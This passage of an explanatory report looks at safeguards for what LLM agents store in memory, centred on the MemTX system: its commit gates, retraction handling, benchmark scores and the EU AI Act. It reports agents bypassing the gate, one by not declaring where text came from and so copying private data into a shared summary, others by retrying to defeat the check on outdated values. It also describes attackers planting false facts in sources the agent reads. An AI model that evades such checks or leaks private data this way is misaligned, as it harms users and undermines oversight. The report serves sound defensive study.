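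1. The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority score of at least 0.9. User input and trusted tools fall into that top band.
2. The current time must fall within the period for which the record is valid.
3. The record must not lose a conflict with another value for the same attribute. If someone committed a rival value after the snapshot, MemTX rejects the new record as out of date. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user. This step also stops an agent from republishing private information to a wider audience.
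4. Nothing the record depends on may be awaiting retraction.

A record that passes becomes committed. If the transaction is marked as having effects outside the system, the record also becomes "action-safe", the highest level. MemTX sets aside records that fail and gives a reason.

MemTX divides tools into reversible and irreversible ones, and checks the gate before any irreversible call, such as a refund or an outgoing email. The basic gate blocks the call while any tentative record from outside the snapshot, including one of the agent's own, awaits a decision. The agent therefore has to commit or abandon its claim about order 841 before it can pay the refund. A stricter gate, for transactions with outside effects, also requires the snapshot to contain at least one action-safe record.

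If someone later retracts the claim, MemTX follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. What it does next depends on the type of item:

| Item that rested on the retracted claim | What MemTX does |
|---|---|
| Another belief | Revokes it |
| A summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Sets it aside for rebuilding |
| A reversible action | Records that someone should reverse it |
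| An irreversible action | Records it as a leaked effect |

Tether and PACMI have no equivalent of the last two rows, but MemTX only keeps the list. It doesn't carry out the reversal, and it can't recover a refund that has already gone through. Like PACMI, it also withdraws a belief even when the belief has a second, independent justification.

Li and colleagues checked MemTX against its own rules in about 5.5 million possible states and found no violations in the final version. Earlier checks had exposed a bug in which abandoning a transaction did not withdraw everything derived from it. The results show that MemTX follows its protocol within the tested limits, but not that the facts it stores are true.

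### How MemTX performed

No existing benchmark covered these failures, so Li and colleagues wrote their own. The main set has 90 cases from fields such as travel, finance and medicine. In 60 of them, a trap such as a wrong tool result or a late, outdated entry could lead the agent to a bad action. The other 30 are legitimate tasks, so a system that blocked everything would fail them. A second set of 56 harder cases, 40 of them traps, combines several problems. The tools are simulated, and a program grades the results by fixed rules.

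The researchers compared MemTX with eight alternatives. Five were their own versions of published systems, and the other three were variants of those with one MemTX feature added. The table gives the percentage of cases each model completed correctly.

| Model | Main set: MemTX | Main set: best alternative | Harder set: MemTX | Harder set: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 82.2 | 87.5 | 67.9 |
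| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1 | 67.8 | 51.8 | 44.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2 | 81.1 | 91.1 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 77.8 | 92.9 | 76.8 |

MemTX led clearly on the main set with four of the five models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it finished two cases behind Cordon, which is a statistical tie. Cordon is a system that wraps tool calls in transactions, and Li and colleagues had added cascading retraction to it for this comparison. On the harder set, MemTX was well ahead with GPT-5.5 too.

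In a separate test of 24 refund episodes, MemTX never allowed an irreversible action based on a wrong value, with any of the models. The alternatives did so in 12.5% to 50% of episodes. MemTX's result is encouraging, but if the episodes were a random sample, its true rate could still be as high as about 12%, which is far too high where mistakes are dangerous.

The comparison also favours MemTX by design. Li and colleagues chose the six kinds of failure and built MemTX to prevent them. In the harder set, each group of traps requires one particular part of MemTX, so a system without that part can't handle that group. These results show that the parts work, but a test written by someone else would give better evidence of how often they are needed.

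All the results above used only the basic gate. Li and colleagues tested the stricter gate separately with all five models. Once the store held enough action-safe records, the stricter gate made little difference, except that the weakest model, Qwen2.5-14B, completed slightly fewer of the harder cases. When the store was new and they applied the stricter gate to every transaction, the agents completed 13 to 17 fewer of the 56 harder cases. When they applied it only where the task named an irreversible tool, the agents lost far fewer cases, at most four of the 90 main ones, and with some models the gate stopped a few more traps. Agents that have just started learning about their surroundings normally have a new store, so applying the stricter gate to every transaction reduces task completion most at that stage.

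### What can still get past the gate

MemTX's first check relies on the confidence the writer reports. If an extractor misreads a log and records "the drawer is unlocked" with a confidence of 0.9, and nothing in the store conflicts with it, the entry passes all four checks. When Li and colleagues removed the confidence check in runs controlled by a script instead of a language model, the success rate didn't change. MemTX protects against unfinished, outdated and conflicting entries, but it would need something like EvoBelief's requirement for independent evidence to catch a fact that was false from the start.

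The stricter gate also has a gap, because it requires at least one action-safe record but doesn't require that record to be relevant to the action. For example, a verified delivery address could satisfy the gate before a refund.

Li and colleagues also report failures that none of the nine systems prevented. In one group of cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every system failed all of these cases with every model. MemTX can block the copy if the agent declares where the text came from, but GPT-5.5 didn't declare it and so bypassed the check. Missing links of this kind also weakened Tether.

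An agent could also get a rejected entry accepted by trying again. When MemTX refused an outdated value, the agent opened a new transaction, whose snapshot already contained the newer value. The check for late arrivals no longer applied, so the outcome depended on which source had more authority. With three of the five models, retrying defeated the check in every system.

### Facts that someone plants on purpose

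The false facts discussed so far were accidental, but an attacker can also place a false statement in a web page, document or tool result that the agent will read, hoping the extractor will store it.

Several of the tests that catch honest mistakes work less well when an attacker plants a false statement in a source. A support test passes the statement because the source does contain it. Checking a second source helps only if the attacker doesn't control that one too. An attacker can also choose a false reassurance that permits a dangerous action, whereas random errors are spread over harmless and harmful topics.

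MemTX's tests include false tool results, but its rule for trusted sources would help an attacker who compromised one of them, because a trusted source skips the confidence check and overrides sources with less authority. EvoBelief is harder to fool because it requires claims to be tested against the world, so an attacker would have to control what happens and not just what the agent reads. Once someone identifies a compromised source, the system can use provenance records to find and withdraw what came from it, but it can't undo actions the agent has already taken.

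### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed uses such as deciding university admissions or assessing creditworthiness. The article does not apply to agents that play text games or to most agents that write software.

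According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and keep it throughout its life. The provider must declare the level and the measure in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum figure, and the choice of measure can matter a great deal. Systems tested on HaluMem, for example, scored far higher on target precision than on accuracy, and a provider would prefer to declare target precision.

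The article also covers systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their developers must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, which the law calls feedback loops. An agent that follows a false rule, records the result and extracts the rule again fits this description well in ordinary language, but less certainly in law. A court might have to decide whether an agent with fixed weights "continues to learn" when its fact store grows, and whether a false statement about a drawer is a "biased" output.

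The article requires a system to be resilient against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its behaviour, for example by poisoning its training data. This general duty seems broad enough to cover facts planted in a fact store, although a fact store is not training data in the usual sense.

None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and moved the start dates for the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

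The amendment also removed machinery, a category that includes many robots, from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the separate machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### What human reviewers can catch

The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Oversight is appealing for learned facts because a person can read "(0,2) is ice", compare it with the board and delete it if it is wrong. NELL's researchers limited some of its errors with a few minutes of work every two weeks.

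Clinicians depend on the same safeguard. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, they considered their scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submitting it. At Davis, a scribe's supplier measured how much physicians changed in 960 of the notes. The median change was 9% of the words, and physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The physician may have read an unedited note closely or not at all, and some of these notes may have needed no changes, since two-thirds of the rated notes had no errors worth scoring.

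The first obstacle to having people check learned facts is the number of facts. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to rate 20 notes. The median physician rated 11, despite reminders and a form that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. MemOS stored about 72,000 entries for HaluMem's 20 fictional users, and reading them all once would take 200 hours at ten seconds per entry.

Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare and plausible. At the rate Asgari and colleagues found, a reviewer reads about 67 sound sentences for every hallucinated one. A cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* found that its scribe had turned the drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, which any reader would notice. The clinic also caught a line that advised a patient who had described past cancer treatment to continue chemotherapy. That line would look normal in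 a medical record, and only someone who knows the case would spot the error.

The AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). But a reviewer who is aware of this bias still needs a way to check an entry.

Physicians can check notes against their own memory because they were in the room, which a reviewer of an agent's fact store usually can't do. Someone reading "the drawer is unlocked" a week later needs to see the observation behind the entry, and Copilot's citations to lines of code are one way to provide it. Even with that observation, the reviewer can't tell from the list which facts are missing, and omissions were the most common error in the Davis notes.

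It makes sense to have people concentrate on checking the few entries that could permit an irreversible action. They should check "the gas is off" carefully, while "cupboard 2 holds plates" can wait until the robot opens the cupboard. Even a correctly approved entry can go out of date, for example if someone approves "the gas is off" in the morning and someone else turns the gas on at noon. The robot can still use the entry for planning, as long as it reads a gas sensor immediately before it lights anything.
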